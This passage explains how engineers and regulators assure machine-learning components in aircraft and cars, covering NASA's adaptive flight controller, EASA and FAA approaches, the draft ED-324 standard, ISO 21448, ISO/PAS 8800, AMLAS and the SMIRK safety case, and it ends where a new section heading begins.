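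NASA faced a version of this problem in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adapted in flight. The network was meant to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The flight computer calculated how an undamaged aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. When the real aircraft responded differently, the network changed its weights to correct the difference.

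For a simplified controller of this kind, engineers can prove that the adaptation will not run away. Let *e* be the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one, let *w* be the error in the network's estimate of the damage, and let *x* be a measured signal such as the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Suppose that:

- the response error changes at the rate −*ke* + *wx*, where *k* is a positive number set by the conventional controller;
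- the learning rule changes the estimate at the rate −*gex*, where *g* is the speed of learning.

The function *V* = *e*²/2 + *w*²/(2*g*) combines both errors in a single measure. Its rate of change is *e*(−*ke* + *wx*) − *wex*, which simplifies to −*ke*². This is never positive, so *V* never grows, and neither error can exceed a limit set by the starting value of *V*. Engineers can prove this in advance for every sequence of weights the controller might learn.

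The proof does not show that *w* shrinks to zero, so the estimate of the damage can stay wrong indefinitely. It also assumes that the damage is constant and that the control surfaces respond at once. If they respond late or have already reached their limits, the two *wex* terms no longer cancel and the conclusion does not follow.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes NASA tests that simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the aircraft's movable tail surfaces. With adaptation switched on, pitch response generally improved, but in roll the pilot tended to fall into an oscillation, in which his corrections and the aircraft's response got out of step.

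In another test, NASA made the aircraft suddenly less stable. Bosworth (2008) found in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System* that the adaptive system improved its stability margins and followed the desired response more closely than the controller without adaptation. But the network kept changing as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so a measurement early in the flight did not describe the controller flying the aircraft later.

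NASA limited some of the danger with a safety monitor. *Neural Net Safety Monitor Design* (Larson, 2007) describes how it protected the pilot and airframe from excessive forces if the network suddenly commanded full movement of a control surface. The researchers could therefore fly the experiment without first proving that the network would always behave sensibly. The monitor did not prevent the roll oscillation, which could occur without such a command.

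Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) examined what would have to change before civil aircraft could use adaptive software in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA. The central obstacle they found was the rule that developers must completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. A limit on a command or a bound on an error can meet that rule, because engineers can state and check it in advance. It is much harder to verify that an aircraft will handle well after it has adapted, since that claim covers states the controller has not yet reached and damage that nobody has described.

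Aircraft designers already get some of the benefit of in-flight learning by using gain scheduling instead. On the ground, they calculate and test controller settings for many combinations of speed and altitude, and the aircraft switches between them in flight. The van could likewise carry three tested time limits, for good, worn and poor brakes. Engineers can specify and trace every setting and switch. But they can prepare settings only for conditions they have thought of, and NASA's network was meant for damage that nobody had planned for.

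## How has aviation extended the V-model?

NASA's adaptive flight controller remained an experiment. Civil aviation regulators have started with the easier case of a network that developers train on the ground and then leave unchanged. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE argued in its Statement of Concerns that even this network breaks the chain of requirements in DO-178C. The committee and EASA both propose adding a second V to the V-model, turning it into a W.

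### Along the four strokes of the W

On the first stroke, engineers write requirements for the learned component, collect data and train a model. On the second, they check the trained model. On the third, they convert it for the computer that will run it in service. On the fourth, they check the converted model and integrate it with the rest of the system. The pedestrian detector can illustrate these steps, although aviation rules do not apply to cars.

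Engineers first draw a boundary around the learned part. SAE International and EUROCAE call what is inside a machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the detector, this includes the programs that shrink each camera image and turn the network's outputs into boxes. A team therefore cannot approve the network alone and then feed it images prepared differently. The programmed decision rule stays outside the boundary, where the conventional process still applies.

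The constituent then needs requirements. Some are performance targets, such as a maximum miss rate for children 13 metres away, and others define the conditions in which it must work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions the whole system faces and "operational design domain" for a more detailed description that applies to the constituent.

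Suppose the system must detect people between 1.0 and 1.8 metres tall at distances of 13 to 40 metres. The network receives images, so the engineers convert these ranges into heights in pixels. If a person's height in the image is 1,000 pixels times their real height divided by their distance, a 1.0-metre child at 40 metres is 25 pixels tall and a 1.8-metre adult at 13 metres is about 138. The engineers can then require training and test images of people across that range, and trace both limits back to the system's requirements.

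Data management comes next. The team specifies how complete, accurate and representative the data must be, collects and labels them, and checks them against those requirements. It divides the data into three sets: one for training, one for comparing versions during development, and one for testing the final model. Machine-learning developers call the second the validation set, a term largely unrelated to validation in the V-model.

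The team then chooses a type of network and trains it, recording the settings and software used. If the team wants to argue that the training process reliably produces a safe model, EASA expects it to qualify the training tools by showing they are dependable enough for that purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the finished model.

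The team measures the trained model's performance on the independent test set and also tests it on disturbed and unusual inputs, such as noisy images or glare. EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs, a kind of guarantee that the MLEAP project investigated.

### Does the network survive the transfer?

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, with software that is unsuitable for a certified aircraft system. They have to convert the network to run on a smaller computer, and the conversion can change its outputs.

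Rounding is one reason. Suppose the smaller computer stores each weight in 8 binary digits, which allow 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, about 0.0078 apart. Rounding then changes a weight by at most 0.0039. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of 0.5, its sum could be wrong by almost 2 if all the rounding errors are as large as possible and have the same sign. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.04. Most images would still produce the same boxes, but a child's score that was just above the cut-off might now fall below it.

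One of EASA's objectives requires developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The obvious test is to run the same images through the trained and converted models and compare the outputs. The trained model's outputs serve as the expected answers, so the team can use millions of ordinary street images without labelling them.

The draft aviation standard also specifies where this comparison must take place. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, apply to items, which are single pieces of software or hardware. Suppose one item shrinks the image and another runs the network. Each may stay within its permitted rounding error, yet the two errors together may cause the system to miss the child. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore stress that engineers must assess the fidelity of the installed model in the integrated system or software rather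 than item by item.

The last stroke of the W is otherwise the same as the right arm of the V. Engineers integrate the constituent with the conventional software, install both in the vehicle and test them against the system requirements.

### What learning assurance replaces

In aviation, "development assurance" means the planned work that gives confidence in conventional software and hardware. EASA coined "learning assurance" for the machine-learning equivalent. It requires developers to find and correct errors in the data and training, and to show that the machine-learning constituent meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises well enough to new inputs and tolerates disturbances.

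The activities correspond roughly to the six assumptions behind the V-model.

| V-model assumption | Replacement | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify the behaviour fully | Performance targets, a detailed operational design domain and requirements for the data | The right output for an image unlike any in the data |
| Each refinement preserves the level above | Tests of the trained model against its requirements, then a comparison with the installed version | How the requirements led to these particular weights |
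| Every piece of code traces to a requirement | Records that link the original data, the training runs and the finished model | Which weights serve which requirement |
| People can read the design | Methods that explain the model to developers and assessors | Whether an explanation also holds for the next input |
| Structural coverage exposes untested or unintended code | Checks that the test data cover the operational design domain, plus robustness tests | Conditions that nobody listed |
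| An unchanged part stays checked | Fixed weights, an impact analysis for changes to the computer or tools, and monitoring in service | Changes in the world that the monitoring misses |

The comparison between the trained and installed models is the best of these replacements because it has an exact expected result for every input, as a unit test does.

Explanations are a weaker substitute for a readable design. When developers cannot fully understand a model's logic, EASA expects them to add other safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for use on board, in air traffic control or in maintenance. Applied literally, this position would exclude most image-recognition networks.

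EASA's objectives leave the choice of tools and methods to developers, which an experienced team may welcome. But Werner and colleagues point out that one objective, a quantified limit on errors with new inputs, is hard to meet because the mathematical bounds available for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. If a developer submits such a bound anyway, the assessor will need some basis for deciding whether it meets the objective.

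### The draft standard

An international committee wrote DO-178C, and both EASA and the FAA accept it. SAE International and EUROCAE want to produce a standard for machine learning that both regulators will also accept. It will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324, and will sit between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual items. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

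The first edition will have a narrow scope:

- Developers must use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer.
- The model must not adapt in service.
- The component's level must be no higher than DAL C, or AL 3 or SWAL 2, the corresponding limits for air traffic systems.

Engineers still begin with a conventional hazard assessment. If the assessment assigns the component DAL A or B, they cannot use the standard. The committee intends this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first edition also excludes human factors and information security.

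DAL C applies when a failure could have a major effect, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, but not a hazardous or catastrophic one. The usual limit for a major failure on a large aircraft is about one in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need one year without a failure to demonstrate that it meets this limit, and 10,000 years for the catastrophic limit of one in a billion hours. These limits formally exclude software faults, but the calculation supports the committee's cut-off, because at DAL C experience in service can reveal within a reasonable time that an assurance process is not working.

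EASA has set a similar limit. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will not initially accept learned components at DAL A or B, and a developer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system.

The standard was not yet available in October 2026. The committee's first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened the draft for comment from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It lists a target date of 30 June 2027 for the supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. In reinforcement learning, a program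 learns by trial and error, using rewards instead of labelled examples.

The delay to the use cases may matter as much to developers as the delay to the standard. A small manufacturer can read that its data must be representative, but an accepted example would show how much evidence is enough.

### Europe's rules

EASA began with guidance and is now turning it into regulation. Its first concept paper, published in December 2021, covered systems that assist people (Level 1). The second, published in March 2024, added systems in which people and AI work as a team (Level 2). EASA cautions that the second paper's objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, though applicants can use them to prepare for certification.

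In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August. It adds Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. Because EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has and DALs describe how serious its failure would be, a Level 1 system can still have a demanding DAL if pilots rely on its advice in an emergency.

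The regulation itself is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems must be incorporated into aviation law. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace, it applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will address reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI later. The first edition of ED-324, by contrast, will leave out unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers.

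EASA told Halldale that it will deliberately limit the criticality of AI systems at first and will not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers will have to train models offline and introduce each new one through a controlled, documented change. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

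EASA's first proposal is generic, so the agency planned a second for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the second proposal had not appeared as of 10 September 2026. Comments on the first had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

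EASA wanted ED-324 in time to support its rulemaking, because the rules would set objectives and the standard would offer an accepted way to meet them. The proposed rules have been out for almost a year, but the standard has still not been published. Meanwhile, EASA handles early applications through conditions written for each project, so European practice is more case-by-case than EASA's long series of papers suggests.

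### A network that recommends altitudes

The FAA began with individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it tells applicants to work within the existing certification system, start with low-criticality functions and expand as experience grows. Where existing rules don't cover a proposal, the FAA and the applicant can record an agreed solution in an issue paper, a document about a single certification question. AIA, the US aerospace trade association, supports this approach and wants new rules only where regulators find gaps.

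Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, used the issue-paper process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests a suitable altitude to the pilots. An airliner becomes lighter as it burns fuel, so its most economical altitude changes during the flight. Collins replaced an algorithm that required a lot of computation with a compact neural network.

Collins submitted to the FAA a white paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network was DAL D and had to meet all the usual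 requirements for that level.

Darren Cofer, one of the three researchers who describe the case, works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The issue paper settles only how Collins can demonstrate compliance and does not show how well the network has performed in service.

The cruise-level adviser was an easy case. Pilots can ignore a poor altitude recommendation from the network, and following one would normally waste fuel rather than endanger the aircraft. More importantly for verification, the older algorithm can calculate an expected answer for any valid input.

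Suppose the algorithm has five inputs, such as the aircraft's weight and the wind, and engineers choose 20 values for each. That makes 3.2 million combinations. If the algorithm takes a tenth of a second per combination, one computer can label them all in less than four days, with no human labellers and no labelling mistakes. The engineers can then compare the two programs on a million new, randomly chosen flights. If the programs never differ by more than 1,000 feet, then by the 3/*n* rule the rate of larger differences is at most about three in a million, provided the sample resembles real flights.

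None of this would work for the pedestrian detector, because no slower program can supply the correct bounding boxes for every image. The adviser is much more like the ACAS Xu networks. The Collins case therefore shows that the FAA can accept a neural network, but it provides little evidence of how the agency would judge one that does something conventional software cannot.

### Six properties of the finished model

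Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis in ED-324 on development processes rather than on evaluating the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. Applicants would set requirements for each one and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. For a cruise-level adviser, the evidence might look like this:

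| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data | Share of those cases in which the network and the algorithm recommend the same altitude |
| Behaviour | The output inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Recommendations at normal weights, and at a weight above the permitted maximum |
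| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average difference from the algorithm on new flights, in feet |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | Probability that a recommendation is within 1,000 feet of the algorithm's |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Change in the recommended altitude when the weight rises by 100 kg |
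| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values | Number of cases for each range of weight, wind and temperature |

"Precision" does not have its usual machine-learning meaning here.

The definition of behaviour is also unusual because it classes every output inside the operational design domain as intended. Under this definition, a detector's failure to spot a child in ordinary daylight would count as intended behaviour. The mistake would have to show up in the FAA's other characteristics, as poor precision or a high expected error.

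The FAA's position resembles the National Research Council's argument in 2007 that following a process is not direct evidence of a safe product.

Measurements of the finished model can mislead. If almost identical images ended up in both the training set and the test set, the expected error would look very low. An assessor could not discover the duplication by examining the deployed network, but might find it quickly by checking how the developers had divided their data. The regulator therefore needs the development records as well as the measurements, to judge whether the measurements are trustworthy.

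The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis. EASA's objectives already include performance measures, robustness and a limit on errors with new inputs, and the FAA's criterion of data completeness is hard to establish without good records of where the data came from. A standard could reasonably require both approaches and use the measured properties to judge whether the model is acceptable.

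Until the regulators agree, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could make some applications uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US-EU agreement, under which each authority can accept the other's findings. An avionics company can also design its components to meet the stricter requirement wherever the two regulators differ, although it will pay for work that one of them does not require.

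### Does the added V supply a specification?

The new activities on the first two strokes of the W supply part of a specification, because the team must write down the operating conditions, the required performance and the properties of the data before training starts. An assessor can then object that the data contain no examples of children at dusk, or that a miss rate of 2% is too high, as a reviewer of conventional software can object to a requirement.

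The team still has no rule that gives the right output for each image. The FAA comes close to stating this in its description of data completeness, where it treats the modelling data as defining the intended behaviour. Engineers can fill any gap between the cruise-level adviser's examples by running the old algorithm again, but they cannot do this for the detector.

A more detailed operational design domain narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Werner and colleagues tested their method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its stored advice, and produced a more detailed description than others had for the same task. PYCASX's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so a list of ranges can describe them fully. But a range of 25 to 138 pixels for a pedestrian's apparent height leaves out almost everything else about the image.

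Once the team has approved the trained model, that model becomes a complete specification for the third and fourth strokes of the W, because it gives an exact output for every possible input. The committee's slides from August 2025 describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, which makes sense if "correct" means that the installed network does what the trained one did. The same slides equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors, which is the standard the trained model had to meet before approval.

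A detector can be unsafe even if testing shows that it exactly matches the trained network. If the trained network misses people in long coats, an exact copy will miss them too.

So the added V mainly imposes discipline on work that developers do without a full specification. EASA (2026) seems to accept this, since it told a conference of aviation regulators that the behaviour of such systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements. The discipline is still valuable because it should catch mislabelled images, missing conditions, contaminated test sets and faulty conversions, all of which could harm passengers. To measure how many such errors it catches, a trial could give several teams the same task and hide known faults in their data.

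Developers who want to go above DAL C need a different kind of argument. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* attempts one for a neural network at DAL A, the highest level. It uses the Overarching Properties, an alternative to long lists of process objectives. Developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. The paper works out what evidence and assumptions this would take, including requirements that address the risks of an unpredictable component. The first property is the hardest to establish for a learned component, because it calls for a complete definition of behaviour, which training data cannot provide.

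## What do road-vehicle and cross-industry standards ask for instead?

Aviation's first standard for machine learning will exclude components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The car industry would struggle to adopt that limit, because cars already on sale use learned detectors to decide when to brake for pedestrians. Under its newer standards, manufacturers can use such components where failure would be dangerous, but they are expected to find out where the components perform poorly and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

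### Hazards without a malfunction

A pedestrian detector that misses a man in a long coat has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not cover the failure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such cases in ISO 21448, a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), published in 2022.

ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the project page for the next edition, defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Some are insufficiencies of specification, as in Tempe, where Uber's developers had not properly provided for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Others are insufficiencies of performance, such as missing the man in the long coat. Engineers have to deal with both kinds, even if the software meets every requirement they wrote.

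The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who reads messages because she trusts the brake, and mistakes by remote staff, like the Waymo employee who answered "No" about the school bus. It excludes deliberate attacks and functions for which engineers have long-established methods, such as airbags.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them:

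| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crossing in daylight, whom the detector finds in tests | A person in a dark coat at dusk, whom it misses in tests |
| Unknown | A person under an umbrella, whom nobody has tested but the detector would find | A person carrying a mattress, whom nobody has tested and the detector would miss |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines how a team works through these scenarios. The team first analyses the risks in the intended function. If a risk is unacceptable, the team looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun or dark clothing, and judges how the system responds to them. If the response is not good enough, the team changes the function, for example by adding a sensor, training on more images or restricting the conditions in which the system operates.

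During verification, the team then tests the system in the known hazardous scenarios. During validation, it searches for unknown ones. When a test driver meets the person with the mattress, that scenario becomes known and the team has to deal with it like any other. The process ends when the team judges that the remaining risk is small enough.

Once somebody has seen a person carrying a mattress, it is easy to add that case to the list, but it is harder to estimate how many similar surprises remain. One statistical method, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of surprises that have occurred exactly once. Suppose 10,000 encounters reveal 30 kinds of hazardous scenario, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter will reveal a new kind of hazardous scenario is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

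The estimate applies only to roads and seasons like those in the sample. It also doesn't predict what the next surprise will be, so engineers can use it to decide whether to keep searching but not to prepare the detector for that surprise.

### From missed stop signs to a data set

ISO 21448 is mainly about the vehicle's function, and it leaves teams to work out what their training data must contain. In December 2024, ISO published more detailed requirements in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

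The British standards body BSI has published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It follows a camera system that finds stop signs, from the vehicle's requirements down to the training images.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Detect stop signs in the correct place in 95% of the images in which one is within 80 metres |
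| Learned component | Avoid reporting a stop sign that does not exist, with a probability above 99% per image |
| Learned component | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model | Keep that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data | Use images like those from the vehicle's camera, showing only UK signs |
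| Data | Draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part |
| Data | Include equal numbers of every sign and every workable combination of conditions |

The engineers first convert the permitted misses per 1,000 miles into a probability of missing each sign. Hawkins does not state the permitted number, but if it is one and a car meets 500 stop signs in that distance, the system may miss at most one sign in 500. Since the camera takes many pictures of each sign, the engineers also decide how many detections the car needs before it stops, and how far away it must start braking. They use these figures to derive the 95% and the 80 metres.

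Because errors persist from image to image, a detector can meet the 95% target by always finding 19 stop signs out of 20 and missing the other in every image. The car would then drive through a junction without stopping, which the target is meant to prevent. A limit on consecutive misses, like the one in the York lane-centring study, would rule out such a detector.

The target for false detections is also loose when taken alone. At 20 images a second, an error rate of 1% would mean detecting a non-existent stop sign every five seconds on average, so the car's decision software has to require more than one detection.

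The next step combines all three targets into one number, average precision. It summarises how well a detector balances missed signs against false detections across every cut-off for its scores. It runs from 0 to 1, and a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets the original targets. One that finds 92% of the signs with no false detections scores 0.92 but falls short of the required 95%. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify choosing 0.90. In this case, they could avoid the problem by testing each of the three targets separately.

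The data come from about 52,000 pictures of German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign. The developers removed signs that do not apply in the UK, merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. They found too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. They set aside 20% of the pictures in each class for internal testing.

The example's data falls short of the data requirements as written. The six conditions have three or four settings each, giving 1,728 combinations. Showing each of the 43 classes once in every combination would take about 74,000 pictures, more than the whole collection, although some combinations may never occur. UK regulations also define hundreds of signs, so a collection with 43 classes cannot include equal numbers of every one. An assessor would have to ask the developers either to reword these requirements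 or to collect much more data.

The developers started from a network previously used on an autonomous truck, trained many candidates and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Separate staff then prepared the verification data, which included combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.

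To use that result, someone has to work out what thickness of real fog 0.5 corresponds to. If the car may meet thicker fog, the model fails its requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such known weaknesses to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who might respond by limiting how thick the fog can be when the car drives. The verification was also supposed to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver. The score alone cannot show this, because nobody has tested drivers on the same pictures.

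### Building the argument

Hawkins describes a process that builds an assurance argument stage by stage. The final argument covers the requirements, data, model and tests, and becomes part of the vehicle's safety case.

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The main claim is at the top of the diagram. For the pedestrian detector, it might be that the detector contributes acceptably little risk in the stated driving conditions. Below it are narrower claims that together should support it, such as "the test images represent those conditions" and "the miss rate is below the limit". Engineers keep dividing the claims until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. They record assumptions alongside the claims so that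 a reviewer can object to the assumptions as well as the results.

The US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600 in 2020. The standard's main requirement is a safety case for autonomous products that operate without a human supervisor. Its lead author was Koopman, who criticised the use of average failure rates. The standard lists subjects that the safety case must address, along with common mistakes, but does not prescribe a design or a number of test miles. The developer may decide that an item does not apply, but has to explain why. UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team, and calls for measurements in service that can show when a claim has become false.

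The University of York's AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, concentrates on the learned component. It has six stages, and developers produce part of the safety case at each one. For the emergency brake, they would work as follows:

1. **Scoping.** They describe the car, its driving conditions and the detector's role, and identify the hazards to which the detector could contribute.
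2. **Requirements.** They translate the safety requirements into terms that suit a network, such as a maximum miss rate at 13 metres.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, collect them in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and check each set.
4. **Learning.** They train the detector, record their decisions and compare the candidates on the internal test set.
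5. **Verification.** They test the chosen detector on images that had no influence on its training.
6. **Deployment.** They install it in the car and test whether the whole system meets its safety requirements.

A bad result at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows that the component misses many pedestrians in rain, the team may have to revise the requirements for rain, collect more images and train again.

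AMLAS includes argument patterns, which are ready-made diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. They save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. For example, a pattern might require evidence that the test data are complete, and a hurried team could fill in the name of its data report without checking what "complete" means for the roads its vehicle will use.

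AMLAS applies to components that developers train in advance on labelled examples. Hawkins helped develop it, and Paterson and colleagues use the same sort of road-sign detector to explain it. The BSI example therefore shows that the method fits ISO/PAS 8800, but does not independently test whether the method works.

### A completed safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published its software, data and safety case so that others could examine them. They believe they were the first outside the York group to apply AMLAS in full.

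A simulated radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images too unlike the training data, and a few programmed rules reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

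The researchers deliberately chose easy conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, the safety case contains all 34 items that AMLAS requires, including requirements, data specifications, training records, test results and a log of erroneous behaviour.

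A reviewer can follow the hazard of a missed pedestrian to a requirement that the network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A table links this to a data requirement for images of every type of pedestrian in the driving conditions, and the test report gives the measured miss rate. The internal tests produced these results for the pedestrian network on its own:

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
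|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" within 80 metres | At least 93% | 95.9% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.3% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.42% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.24% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position within 80 metres | At most 50 cm | 12.7 cm at worst |

The pedestrian network failed the requirement for false detections, mostly because it mistook cones and spheres for people. Adding the anomaly detector reduced the rate to 0.012%. Across the whole internal test set, the detector cut false detections from 711 to 20 but increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 191 to 212.

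Borg and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting such measures among their main lessons. The 95.9% figure is the number of detected pedestrians divided by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. The actual detector found 99.8% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. The last 13 false detections in that range were real pedestrians whose boxes were the wrong size, and braking for them would have been correct.

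The number of images also makes the test look larger than it was. The 135,139 pedestrian images show only two computer-drawn people, a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual clothes, in 616 scenarios each. The results are good evidence that the detector recognises these two figures at different distances and angles, but weak evidence that it recognises anyone else.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The road workers and children in the simulator's catalogue are all male. The images without pedestrians are particularly unrealistic because they show simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, instead of the animals and roadside objects a real car would meet. The team took its 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable collision rate, and then checked it in the simulator.

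A reviewer has to check the data behind the team's claims. To support the claim that the data are balanced by age, the team reports that children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians. That is true of the whole collection, but the team reserved the only child for the verification set, so the network trained on three adults and no children. Although this makes verification a harder test, the 12.5% figure is not evidence that the network had learned what children look like.

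The second problem is that the tests of the complete brake do not cover every pair of conditions, although Borg and colleagues say they do. They reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios, but pairing each of the six types of pedestrian with each of the five walking directions takes at least 30. Their list leaves out nine of these pairs, including a child walking straight towards the car.

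### Can an argument rationalise a decision already made?

Leveson, a safety engineering researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. They are under more pressure to do this if the company has already built the product and announced a launch date. Leveson wanted analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

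In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The review found that preparing it had become a paper exercise because many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying.

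Defenders of safety cases usually reply that an independent reviewer should challenge the argument. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, but the Nimrod Review found that the adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. Independence therefore helps only if reviewers have time to read the evidence and the authority to reject it. Publishing a safety case can also help, since outsiders can then check details such as the number of scenarios in SMIRK, but most manufacturers keep theirs private.

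A team can estimate how many problems its reviewers have missed. The SMIRK researchers formally inspected two of their main documents and used a method called capture-recapture to make this estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so we would guess that her 15 are half of all the problems, for a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. If both reviewers tend to miss the same things, as colleagues with similar training often do, the number remaining is higher.

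Defenders also point to evidence from service. A safety case for the brake might claim that it brakes without cause less than once in a million miles. The manufacturer can count such events in customers' cars and withdraw the claim if there are too many. UL 4600 calls for measurements of this kind. They are much harder to dismiss than an argument written before launch, but they can be collected only after people have been exposed to the risk, and collecting enough data on rare events such as deaths takes a long time.

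Leveson's objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that the project team writes at the end and no outsider challenges. It is a weaker reason to return to a list of required techniques, because the people who fill in that list are under the same pressure. A reviewer of a safety case at least has an explicit claim to disprove. Writing the claims and test limits before seeing the results would also make it harder to fit the argument to them.

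### What applies now?

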